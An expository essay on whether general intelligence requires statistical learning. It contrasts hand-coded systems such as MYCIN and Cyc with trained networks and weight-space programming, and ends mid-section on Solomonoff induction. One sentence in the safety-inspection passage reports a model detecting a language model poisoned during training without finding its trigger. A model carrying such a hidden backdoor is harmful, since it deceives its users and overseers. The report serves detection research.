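# Is statistical learning necessary for general intelligence? Handwritten programs, brain simulation and learned models compared

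## The question, and what counts as statistical learning

Statistical learning means setting a model's adjustable numbers, or its structure, from data so that the model predicts well on cases it has not seen. The method dominates present-day AI, but the dispute over whether a generally intelligent machine has to be made this way is older than that dominance. Two other routes have had serious backers. One is to write the intelligence as an explicit program, meaning rules or code whose steps a person or a machine can read and check. The other is to copy it by brain simulation, which uses a computer model to reproduce a nervous system's activity from its measured structure.

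People on different sides of this dispute often misunderstand each other because they confuse the form a system's knowledge takes with how that knowledge got there.

### Two tasks

In the school method for multiplying two seven-digit numbers, you multiply the first number by each digit of the second, shift each partial result one place further left than the last, and add up the columns, carrying as you go. A program that does this takes perhaps a dozen lines, and it also works for numbers with seven thousand digits. A programmer can write it without collecting any examples of multiplication. If the program has no bugs, it gives the right answer for every pair of numbers, including pairs nobody has ever multiplied.

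Most people can recognize a handwritten digit at a glance, yet no one knows a short program for it. A computer receives a scanned digit of 28 by 28 pixels as 784 numbers for shades of grey. *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of the online textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning, starts with the obvious approach of describing shapes, such as a 9 having a loop at the top and a vertical stroke at the bottom right. Making such descriptions precise quickly leads to too many exceptions and special cases. A much cruder rule measures how dark the image is and picks the digit with the closest average darkness. It gets 22.25% of 10,000 test images right, compared with about 10% for random guessing, and even this rule has to take its ten averages from data. A small neural network that the chapter trains on 50,000 labelled images reaches 95.42%, and the record in 2013 was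 99.79%.

*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at Google DeepMind, contrasts arithmetic and deduction with image and speech recognition. Arithmetic and deduction have clear rules, so every well-formed input has a well-defined set of correct answers. In image or speech recognition, only the data define the solution, so a 7 is whatever people write and read as a 7. Much ordinary programming is also defined by data in this way. *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) lists alerting on the important lines of a log, repairing malformed data files and ranking search results by what the searcher meant.

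General intelligence is the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including ones the system was not built for. This generality matters because, according to *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015), the narrower a machine's function, the less learning it needs, and a programmer should be able to write the solution by hand for very specialised behaviour. A simple translating machine might need to learn only until it had stored its vocabulary, after which its makers could turn learning off.

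### What makes learning statistical

Almost any program responds to data, so "learning from data" is too loose a definition. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) distinguishes a broad sense of learning from a statistical one. In the broad sense, learning is any computational process that uses input data to improve performance. A classical chess program learns in this sense when it registers its opponent's move and chooses a reply, and so does a word processor that changes the font when the user picks a new one. These are pre-programmed responses to particular inputs. Statistical learning involves inference from a substantial pool of data, and the possible responses to that data usually vary continuously. Rothschild concedes that the field has no precise definition of statistical learning and no agreed way of marking its boundary. Still, the multiplication program clearly doesn't learn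 statistically, and neither does the word processor, because how it multiplies two numbers doesn't depend on the numbers it received before.

The mathematics makes the statistical sense sharper. Yousef (2019), in *A Review of Statistical Learning Machines from ATR to DNA Microarrays*, describes the task as estimating an unknown probabilistic relationship between inputs and outputs from a limited number of observations. In the notation of György and colleagues, a model with adjustable numbers θ meets an example z and incurs a loss ℓ(z, θ), which is small when the prediction is good. The examples come from some unknown distribution, and the aim is to make the expected loss small:

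L(θ) = E[ℓ(z, θ)]

Nobody can compute this quantity, because nobody has the distribution. The learner therefore makes the average loss small on the n examples it does have:

Lₙ(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(z₁, θ) + … + ℓ(zₙ, θ)]

For well-behaved losses and any θ fixed in advance, the gap between the two is almost certainly of order 1/√n or less, so a hundred times more data shrinks that bound to a tenth. A learner chooses θ after looking at the data, and that case takes further argument, but the same principle holds. The model can predict the class of an image, the next word of a text or the reward for an action, so the definition covers chatbots and game-playing systems as well as digit readers.

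Statistical learning aims for good results on average, for inputs like the ones in training. A correct multiplication program meets a stricter standard, with a small loss even on the worst possible input. György and colleagues call the pursuit of that standard exact learning, an idea they take from Angluin's 1988 work, and they want AI developers to adopt it for deductive reasoning. They object to the averaging but still want systems to learn, because they argue that natural language varies so much that a system's best chance of handling it is to learn it.

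### How training sets the weights of a network

A neural network is a large formula made of small, similar units. Each unit multiplies its inputs x by numbers called weights, w, adds a constant b, and passes the total through a fixed function σ, so its output is σ(w·x + b). In the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in the 1950s and 1960s, σ jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Later units use a function that rises smoothly, so a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output, and the network can be improved gradually. The units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next. The textbook's digit network has 784 inputs, a middle layer of 30 units and ten outputs, one per digit, which gives it 23,860 adjustable weights and constants.

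These start out random. The training program runs ten labelled images through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, uses calculus to find which way to change each number to reduce the error, and changes each one slightly in that direction. It then repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, with the next ten images. After one pass through the training images, the network got 9,129 out of 10,000 correct, and after 29 passes it got 9,542. The whole program is 74 lines long and contains nothing about loops or strokes, because everything specific to handwriting is learned and stored in the weights.

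But a network does not have to get its weights this way. A perceptron with two inputs, each with a weight of −2, and a constant of 3 outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. As Neural Networks and Deep Learning points out, this is a NAND gate, and engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates. Someone could therefore build a multiplier out of perceptrons by hand, and it would be a neural network that involved no statistical learning.

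### Form and source

So the form of the knowledge (readable symbols or weights) is separate from its source (an author, a fit to data, or a copy of a brain).

| Source of the knowledge | Readable symbols | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Written by an author | The program for long multiplication | A game-playing network whose weights a language model wrote out |
| Fitted to data | A program found by search that accounts for example characters | The trained digit network |
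| Copied from a brain | No established example | A simulation built on a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses |

Most of the argument has compared the multiplication program with the trained digit network, as if each form always came from the same source. The other cells contain systems for which that assumption is false.

Readable knowledge can come from data. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) describes progress on recognising handwritten characters by probabilistic program induction, which searches for an explicit program that accounts for the examples. Similarly, Rothschild notes that builders of Bayesian models in cognitive science tend to specify the possible hypotheses in traditional symbolic terms. They then use evidence to determine how much to believe each one, so the models are both symbolic and statistical.

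An author can also write a network's weights directly. In November 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced the term "weight-space programming". *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) explains that this means a language model reads and writes a network's weights directly, guided by a description in ordinary language, without gradient descent. At the Alan Turing Institute, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the MIT experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They asked OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra for a network to play Breakout, a game in which a paddle keeps a ball in the air. Astra had to write all 20,486 weights in a single reply, without running any code. Its three networks scored 514, 550 and 307, against 517 for the original. Two models then separately translated one of Astra's networks back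 into Python, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), which tried the technique on unpublished games, calls the results "programs in network form".

Goworek and colleagues also asked Astra to write a network that reads handwritten digits, without giving it any images. The networks it wrote averaged 49.6% accuracy. A simple classifier that compares each image with the average image of each digit got 82.0%, and a network of the same shape as Astra's, trained on 60,000 images, got 96.7%. The gap between the two tasks appears here too, with the form held fixed.

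Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a leaderboard for the smallest transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. One list is for networks whose weights were found by a general training method, and the other is for networks whose weights someone set analytically. The smallest trained entry has 62 parameters and the smallest hand-coded one has 10. Papailiopoulos describes a hand-coded entry as a constructive proof that the architecture can represent addition, whether or not training would find the solution. Much of the dispute over whether general intelligence requires statistical learning is about how to find a solution, which is a separate problem from showing that a network can represent one.

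Brain simulation also uses data, but the data are measurements of the particular brain it is meant to copy. It becomes statistical learning if researchers tune the values they could not measure so that the model's output predicts new recordings. Other systems can also combine methods. For example, a language model that calls a calculator to do multiplication uses both trained weights and a handwritten program.

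### Three senses of "necessary"

The claim that statistical learning is necessary might mean that, in principle, no system made in any other way could be generally intelligent, even with unlimited labour, memory and time. Very little is necessary by that standard. For example, the trained digit network is a list of 23,860 numbers, which someone could in principle have typed without training anything.

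More often people mean necessary in practice, given the labour, data and computing that anyone could muster. *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* makes this kind of claim when it describes speech recognition, object classification and machine translation as already too hard for purely manual programming. Whether such a claim is true can change over time, because it depends on how much human labour programming takes, and that changes once machines can do the programming.

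Statistical learning could also be necessary in origin, meaning that a finished system might run without any statistics, but nobody could have made it without them. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports that an AI agent, working from the contest rules alone, designed an adding transformer with 5 parameters in a single run that took eight minutes and cost $1.05. The transformer added correctly in all 10,010 test cases. The agent fitted none of the five parameters to a data set, but the agent was itself a product of statistical learning. This doesn't establish that adders could not be made without statistical learning, and the leaderboard lists no AI tool for its ten-parameter entry. Astra's digit networks are a more awkward case. They were not trained on any images, but whatever information Astra had about how a handwritten 4 looks came largely from its own training.

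### Who has wanted to know

For cognitive scientists, the question is about people. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that symbol manipulation is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected that neural-network models of the mind treat learning as a kind of statistical modelling. They thought such learning would never yield the systematic rules that much of human thought requires. Rothschild thinks the success of deep learning has badly damaged that objection. He leaves open whether today's AI is a useful model of human learning, but if it is, it supports a modest associationism, the view that minds learn by gradually adjusting associations in response to experience. How much innate, specialised structure human learners start with would remain an open question.

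For AI engineers the question is more practical, because the answer affects what they should build. Scientific American describes a survey in which the vast majority of respondents said that neural networks alone would not be enough. Most thought the systems would also need a large component of symbolic AI, the older approach based on formal rules. Some tasks require reliable deduction, and a system that is only right on average is poorly suited to them. György and colleagues mention insurance premiums and tax law as examples.

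Safety researchers hope they could inspect an explicit system. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) observes that people can generally explain the conclusions of knowledge-based AI, in which symbols have formally defined meanings. They usually cannot explain the conclusions of a system made of trained weights, because nobody chose the numbers. The Breakout experiments suggest that how a system was made matters at least as much as whether it consists of symbols or weights. Astra's network uses only about 4% of its weights, and other models could turn it back into a program. By contrast, when Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games of their own, Astra could recover from the weights where things were on the board, but it mostly missed how the games worked. In 10 runs out of 10, it also picked out a small language model that had been poisoned during training, but it never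 found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour.

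## Writing knowledge in by hand, 1950 to 2025

### Turing's estimate and the child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated how much work it would take to write by hand a program that could pass for a person in typed conversation, a test he called the imitation game. He guessed that it would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage, at least if it didn't have to see. He put the Encyclopaedia Britannica at two billion. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate the job would take sixty people fifty years of steady work, or 3,000 person-years, even if they never threw anything away, and he thought a faster method desirable.

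Turing proposed programming a child's mind instead and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain resembled a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that programmers would only have to write the mechanism. One way to teach this "child machine" was to send it reward signals, which would make whatever had just happened more likely to recur, and punishment signals, which would make it less likely. Turing had taught a small machine a few things this way, but he considered his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. Rewards and punishments also carry very little information, roughly one unit per signal, so he thought the teacher would need to give instructions in a symbolic language as well.

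Turing left open how much programmers should write into the child machine at the start. It might be as simple as possible, or begin with a complete system of logical inference and a store full of definitions and propositions. In his example, the store contains the statement that everything the teacher says is true. When the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine derives the order from its stored facts and starts the homework. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, whereas ordinary programmers aim to understand every step clearly.

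### Symbols and search

By the end of the 1950s there were working programs of both kinds. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote one that learned to play checkers. It looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features, such as which side had more pieces. Samuel chose the features, and the program adjusted the weights to bring its immediate score for a position closer to the score it got by looking further ahead. Samuel reported in 1959 that the program learned to play better than he did in eight to ten hours of play.

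Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote their programs' methods by hand. Their Logic Theorist of 1956 proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. The later General Problem Solver compared the current situation with the goal, picked an important difference, and looked in a table for an action that reduces that kind of difference. If the action wasn't yet possible, making it possible became the new goal. The same procedure worked on many puzzles, but people had to supply the table and describe each puzzle in symbols.

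Newell and Simon generalized from this work in their 1976 lecture *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a physical symbol system as one containing physical patterns that can stand for things and combine into expressions, along with processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. They hypothesized that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" meant that any generally intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" meant that people could organize any large enough physical symbol system to show general intelligence. The second claim implies that a suitable organization exists, but doesn't include a method for finding it.

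Their evidence for sufficiency was two decades of programs that solved puzzles, proved theorems and played games, though each program was narrow. To support necessity, they cited psychological experiments in which people thought aloud while solving problems, and symbolic programs reproduced many of the steps people described. They also noted that nobody had a specific rival account of how intelligence might work, but this argument would weaken if one appeared. Even if the hypothesis is true, it concerns the form of knowledge and leaves open where the knowledge comes from. A child machine that learned all its symbolic rules from a teacher would satisfy it as well as one whose programmers typed them in.

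### Skills that experts cannot state

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus disputed the assumption that people hold their skills as rules. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and in later work with his brother Stuart, he argued that beginners follow explicit rules but experts mostly don't. A learner driver changes gear at a stated speed, while an experienced driver responds to the whole situation. An interviewer who asks an expert for rules is therefore likely to get the rules beginners follow. Rules also need interpreting. If deciding when to apply one rule requires a second, then deciding when to apply the second requires a third, and so on without end.

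Turing had already accepted part of this. He agreed that no set of rules of conduct could cover every eventuality. Drivers can follow the rule of stopping at red lights and going at green ones, for example, but a faulty signal might show both. He denied that this ruled out machine intelligence. A rule of conduct is something a person can consciously follow, whereas a law of behaviour describes how the person's body works, and the body may obey such laws even if no complete set of rules guides the mind. This answers the claim that machines can't be intelligent, but it gives little support to handwritten programs. Turing knew of no way to find laws of behaviour except scientific observation, which he thought could be extremely hard. As an example, he had written a small program that turned one sixteen-figure number into another, and he defied anyone to predict its outputs for new numbers by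 studying its earlier ones.

Another, more practical reply is that a machine can match a skill without reproducing the way people do it. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining enormous numbers of positions and scoring them with a function its engineers had largely designed by hand. Chess suits this approach because its rules are exact and a computer can try out moves at no risk. A program meant to judge whether a patient looks ill has no such rules to search with.

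### Expert systems and their upkeep

Expert systems put the dispute to a practical test. An expert system has a knowledge base of if-then rules, which programmers write after interviewing specialists, and an inference engine, which is a general program that links the rules together. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections. Here are three simplified rules in its style, each with a number for how strongly its conditions support its conclusion:

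- If the patient takes a drug that suppresses the immune system, the patient's defences are weak (0.8).
- If the bacterium is rod-shaped and Gram-negative (a result of a laboratory stain), and the patient's defences are weak, the bacterium is *Pseudomonas* (0.6).
- If the bacterium is rod-shaped and Gram-negative, and the patient has serious burns, the bacterium is *Pseudomonas* (0.4).

To test for *Pseudomonas*, the engine works backwards, finding rules with that conclusion and then checking their conditions. It asks the doctor about the stain, the shape and the burns, but it can work out the state of the patient's defences from the rule about drugs. If the doctor confirms everything, the engine concludes with confidence 0.8 that the patient's defences are weak. It multiplies the confidence of a rule's least certain condition by the confidence of the rule itself, so this line of reasoning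 supports *Pseudomonas* with confidence 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The burns provide separate support of 0.4, which adds that fraction of the remaining distance to 1, giving 0.48 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.69. If the doctor asks why, the program can print the rules it used.

MYCIN performed well in an evaluation that Victor Yu and colleagues reported in 1979, in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*. Eight meningitis specialists judged treatments for ten cases without knowing which came from the computer. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five specialists on Stanford's faculty. MYCIN's lead over the best of the five was only two judgements out of 80, so it is best read as having matched the specialists. Despite this, it never entered routine clinical use.

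Keeping rules up to date was a bigger problem for XCON, an expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out which parts each computer order needed. XCON reportedly saved the company $40 million a year. But in 1987 Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that it had about 6,200 rules, roughly half of which changed every year. That is about a dozen changes every working day, and each new rule could interact with thousands of old ones.

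A computer can apply thousands of rules in a moment, but people have to get them out of experts, write them down, and fix the conflicts between them. Researchers call this difficulty the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) named this labour as one of two main limits on building large software. The other was brittleness, the tendency of programs to break down on problems their builders did not foresee. Doug Lenat's favourite example, retold in Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023), was a medical program that diagnosed his rusty Chevrolet with measles. The program had rules about spots, but according to *Common Sense Reasoning*, an account of Lenat's later work, such programs lack general knowledge, for example that inanimate objects don't get diseases.

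### Cyc's plan

Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, had seen programs run out of knowledge before. His thesis project, the Automated Mathematician, began with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for developing them. It rediscovered prime numbers, then stopped finding anything interesting. Its successor, EURISKO, could also produce new rules of thumb, but it stalled too. According to *Cyc*, Yuxi Liu's April 2025 history of the project, Lenat concluded that people don't get stuck like this because they can draw analogies from a vast store of common sense, and that somebody would have to type that store in. He and his colleagues believed that machine learning and language understanding had both failed to scale up because programs lacked this common sense.

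The Cyc project began in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in *CYC*, puts its initial budget at $50 million. The plan was to encode 400 encyclopedia articles of different kinds by 1988 and about 30,000 by 1993, with a total of 150 person-years of work.

The team soon realized that it should be encoding what the articles left out. Encyclopedias don't explain what every reader already knows, and a machine can't understand them without that knowledge. Lenat (1995) gives the examples that people have to be awake to eat and that they can't remember events that haven't happened yet. Another of his examples is that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

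To find such statements, Cyc's staff read random texts and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. For example, if someone leads a horse into a barn while "its head" is wet, "its" refers to the horse, but if "its roof" is wet, "its" refers to the barn. A staff member would write down that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then look for the most general version that was still usually true, such as that animals have heads. Good generalizations saved a lot of work. Stating separately that a moose is not a mouse, and doing the same for every pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would take on the order of a hundred million rules. Instead, the team loaded the biological classification of species and added one rule telling the system to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other.

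Cyc's rules always had gaps. Liu recounts that they once implied that a bronze statue was still a statue after someone melted it into slag. There was a rule that bronze remains bronze in any form, but none for when a statue stops being a statue. Copeland examined how Cyc handled four old philosophical problems, including the nature of substances and of causes, and found its solutions disappointing.

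### How much would be enough?

Lenat intended hand entry only as a way to get started. Once Cyc contained enough knowledge, it would read ordinary text and add what it learned, at first with human help. After absorbing what people had written, it would run experiments. Cyc was therefore very close to Turing's child machine with logic built in, and Lenat assumed that the machine needed a great deal of knowledge before its education could begin. Neither the reading nor the experiments had to involve statistical learning.

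Forecasts of how much knowledge would be enough kept changing. Lenat and Guha (1990) argued in *CYC*, a midterm report, that the project might be finished in five years. In a 1994 interview, *CYC-O*, WIRED asked Lenat why his estimate of how many rules he needed to capture common sense had grown from one million to two million and then four million. He answered: "We drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are." The table combines the estimates from that interview with forecasts that Liu collected.

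| Year | How much knowledge | What Lenat expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | About 10 million facts | Cyc would learn more easily by reading than by hand entry, from 1994 or 1995 |
| 1994 | 4 million rules, plus 20 to 40 million items of common knowledge | Entry would take another decade |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions | Cyc would match what a typical person knows by 2007 |
| 2015 | 15 million assertions | The pump was 95% primed |

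Liu estimates that Cyc ended up with about 30 million assertions, which took 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The labour was two-thirds of Turing's estimate. If Cyc had come to learn by reading instead of from people typing, the cost of an assertion should have collapsed. Liu finds that it fell about sevenfold after 2015, but he thinks this could simply reflect practice, or the easier job of writing rules for particular customers. Software did make entry faster. *Knowledge Begets Knowledge*, a 2005 paper by Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues from Lenat's company, Cycorp, describes Cyc helping people add to its store of knowledge. But as late as 2023, staff still checked every assertion by hand.

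### How Cyc reasoned

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) works through an example of Cyc's reasoning. The question is whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The relevant rules are that a person's daughter is their child, that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that people who see an event know who did what, that an accomplishment by someone you love makes you happy, and that happy people smile.

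The program starts by assuming that the person isn't smiling, the opposite of what it has to prove. Then it combines statements two at a time. Daughters are children and people love their children, so people love their daughters, so this person loves this girl. After about half a dozen more steps it reaches a contradiction, so it rejects the assumption and concludes that the person is smiling, with the chain of steps as the explanation.

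The logic is sound, but the rules are only usually true. If six rules each hold 95% of the time, independently of one another, all six hold only about 74% of the time. Cyc therefore collects arguments for and against each answer and applies further rules to choose between them. In Lenat and Marcus's example, Fred is a Spaniard, so he probably speaks Spanish at home. But if he lives in Vitoria, where the example assumes most residents speak Basque, Cyc uses the more specific argument and concludes that he probably speaks Basque. Each assertion also belongs to a context, so Cyc can represent Jedi as existing in Star Wars but not in the real world.

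Speed was Cyc's hardest problem. Lenat wanted its language, CycL, to express almost anything people say to each other, including what one country hopes another believes, so it uses higher-order logic, which allows statements about other statements. No procedure can derive every valid conclusion in such a logic, and general methods for deriving even some of them are very slow. Cyc's programmers therefore stored the same knowledge in several forms and wrote specialized reasoning modules. Cyc had 20 of these modules by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One of them handles chains such as Austin being in Texas and Texas being in the United States. It works out all the links in advance, so Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way in a single step.

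Cyc also had a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat eventually noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out, so the team switched it off. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. This undercuts one of the approach's main attractions, that people could write down what is true and leave a general engine to work out the consequences. When Cyc was too slow on a new application, the team asked human experts how they avoided such laborious reasoning, then wrote another module, so the knowledge acquisition bottleneck now applied to methods of reasoning as well as facts.

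### What Cyc could do by 2025

In 2016 Lenat declared Cyc essentially done and turned to selling it. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system that could pick suitable patients for clinical studies and give its reasons. Another system flagged a possible case of insider dealing after an organizational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc took statistical correlations between mutations and diseases and searched for causal chains that could explain them. One chain led from a mutation to early osteoporosis in about ten steps and also predicted slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could check in patients' records.

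These abilities are useful, but Liu found no evidence that they depended on general common sense. The known commercial uses resemble ordinary expert systems and database tools, and Cyc never performed on public benchmarks. In a 2006 test, a system that translated English into CycL produced correct sentences only about half the time. There is still no sign that Cyc can teach itself by reading widely.

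The evidence is thin partly because Cycorp published so little. Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, was sympathetic to the goal of encoding common sense, but wrote that anyone asked to name something interesting done with Cyc would be largely at a loss. He urged Cycorp to choose any task it liked and show that Cyc excelled at it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc's philosophy may not have spread because the system was closed. Cyc's failure is therefore clearest when judged against Lenat's own forecasts, since outsiders have no good measurement of how much common sense it has.

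### The case for Cyc

Lenat died in August 2023, a month after he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus finished their joint paper. They argued that a trustworthy general AI would have to combine a language model with something like Cyc. They conceded that Cyc was often too slow and its knowledge often too narrow, and that ChatGPT was better at conversation. But language models produced references that didn't exist and made mistakes that no person would make. In one of their examples, ChatGPT's output stated that Romeo commits suicide, then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Such examples come from the models of 2023 and are weak evidence now. Their argument about auditing has held up better, because Cyc can list every rule behind an answer and where each rule came from, while a trained network has no comparable record.

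Lenat and Marcus wanted each system to make up for the other's weaknesses. Cyc could check a language model's claims, or generate billions of commonsense statements for training, including things too obvious for anyone to write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe. In return, language models could translate English into CycL. When they asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the result looked plausible but had the date touching the object. They still thought that correcting such drafts might be easier than having Cyc translate the English alone. Liu observes that this fits poorly with Lenat's earlier view that a machine needs a large store of common sense before it can handle language, since he was now looking to networks trained without such a store to help Cyc read.

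Another possible defence is that symbolic AI never had a fair chance, because nobody gave it resources on the scale that neural networks now get. Cyc's $200 million over four decades is modest, since Liu puts the cost of training one large language model at about $100 million. But money was not the only constraint. Lenat and Marcus report that total productivity generally fell when Cycorp tried larger teams, because the work became less coherent. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, also credits Lenat as the first person to try really hard to make symbolic AI work.

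A different logic might have served Cyc better, but people would still have had to write tens of millions of statements, and the statue example shows how hard it is to notice which ones are missing. MYCIN attached numbers to its conclusions to show how certain they were. Cyc's designers dropped such certainty factors before 1989 and used rules for preferring one argument to another in place of probabilities. A system that handled uncertainty better might need fewer special cases, and one with a simpler language might reason faster. Cyc's record can't rule out either possibility.

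Cyc is therefore strong evidence against the practical claim that human authors could write a general intelligence by hand, or even enough of one to learn the rest without statistics. After people had entered thirty million assertions, Cyc still could not take over its own learning, and each new ability required more handwork. This doesn't refute the physical symbol system hypothesis, which allows the symbols to come from any source, and it is little evidence about programs whose authors don't tire or lose track of each other's work.

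Others have taken up Lenat's ambition since his death. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (July 2025), Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues called for another comprehensive store of knowledge in the spirit of Cyc, this time built by a whole community. The 32 signatories include Michael Witbrock, who had worked on Cyc.

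## The theoretical case for learning from data, 1949 to 2015

Cyc's builders could not write down enough common sense, but one failed project doesn't show that every such project must fail. Between 1949 and 2015, mathematicians and computer scientists developed the parts of a more general argument:

1. To act competently in the world, a machine has to compute functions whose shortest descriptions are very long.
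2. People cannot write such descriptions.
3. Computing exactly the right answer is usually infeasible, so the machine needs approximations.
4. Fitting a model to data is the efficient way to find good approximations.

If all four premises hold, building a generally intelligent machine requires statistical learning. A function here is any rule that gives an output for each input, such as the right digit for each image. Its description length is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it.

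### Most functions have no short description

In *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949), Claude Shannon of Bell Labs observed that working out what a given circuit does is easier than finding a circuit that does a given job, especially the best one. He used a counting argument to show how hard finding one can be.

A function with 20 inputs and one output, all either 0 or 1, has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible input combinations. It can give either output for each, so there are 2^(2²⁰) such functions. There are fewer than 2ᵏ programs shorter than k bits, and each computes at most one function. Programs more than 100 bits shorter than a list of all 1,048,576 outputs can therefore compute at most one in 2¹⁰⁰ of these functions. So nearly every function of 20 inputs needs a program of about a million bits.

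The same limit applies to circuits. Jukna's *Boolean Function Complexity* (2012) gives a modern version of Shannon's proof, which counts the ways to wire together AND, OR and NOT gates. His formula implies that circuits with 20 inputs and up to 52,428 gates can compute at most about 2^973,000 of the 2^1,048,576 possible functions, so all the others need more gates.

A lookup table stores the answer to every possible input, so it needs no clever program. With 20 inputs it takes up only 128 kilobytes. But an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, even if each pixel is only black or white. A table giving the digit shown in each possible image would need 2⁷⁸⁴ entries, or about 10²³⁶, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A machine that deals with images therefore needs a description of its function that is far shorter than the table, and very few functions have such a description.

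### Real tasks are not typical functions

Some functions are clearly unusual in this way. Parity, for example, outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. That sentence describes it completely, and 19 gates that each compare two bits can compute it for 20 inputs. But the length of a description also depends on the language used. Jukna shows that writing parity for 20 inputs as a list of alternatives, each specifying the values of some inputs, takes 2¹⁹ = 524,288 alternatives.

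Reading digits is unusual too. The small network described earlier, which read 95% of its test digits correctly, consists of 23,860 numbers, or 763,520 bits at 32 bits each. A fairly good digit reader can therefore be described in less than a million bits, plus a short program for running the network.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, tested whether real data sets are compressible in this sense. Suppose 50,000 photographs each belong to one of ten equally common classes. Storing their class labels directly takes about 166,000 bits. If a trained model always gives the correct label a probability of 90%, a standard code can store the labels in about 7,600 bits, which anyone who has the photographs and the model can decode. The labels are compressible if those bits and the model together take up less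 than 166,000 bits. Goldblum and colleagues compressed both their networks and the labels, and found large savings on image collections and on most of the tables of data they tried. Savings that large would have been almost impossible with random labels.

The argument therefore needs tasks whose descriptions are too long for people to write but far shorter than a lookup table. If the descriptions were nearly as long as the table, no feasible amount of data would be enough to learn the tasks. Counting can't prove that a particular task meets both conditions. Jukna wrote in 2012 that nobody could yet prove that any explicitly given function needs a number of gates that grows faster than in proportion to its number of inputs. There is also no general way to verify that a function has no short program, so a short program for recognizing faces or holding a conversation might exist. No theorem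 establishes Premise 1, but it is plausible because people have looked for such programs for decades without finding them.

### Length is not what stops programmers

Premise 2 is false if it is only about length. Turing said he wrote a thousand binary digits of program a day. At that rate, one programmer could write a million bits in less than three years. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has tens of millions of lines of code, and people wrote most of them by hand.

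The harder problem is knowing what program to write. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), which founded the mathematical study of efficient learning, gives the example of recognizing a table, which people can do without being able to say what procedure they use. Valiant defines learning as acquiring a program by any means other than explicit programming, and thinks it would be especially valuable for such skills.

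Premise 2 is therefore better stated as the claim that people can't write down long descriptions they don't consciously know. This version fits the history of expert systems, whose builders struggled to get specialists to state their rules. It also limits the argument to human authors, because a machine might be able to write down what people can't.

### An ideal predictor that no computer can run

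Premise 3 is false for multiplication, which computers do exactly, but it is more plausible for the general problem of predicting what will happen next. Solomonoff's *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) proposed an ideal solution to that problem, now called Solomonoff induction. It treats everything observed so far as a string of symbols x and considers every program that could have produced x, giving more weight to shorter programs.

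Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain it with coin flips. Feed random bits into a universal computer, one that can run any program. A particular program of length L turns up with probability 2⁻ᴸ. The probability that the computer's output starts with x is therefore the sum, over all programs p whose output starts with x, of their separate probabilities:

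M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

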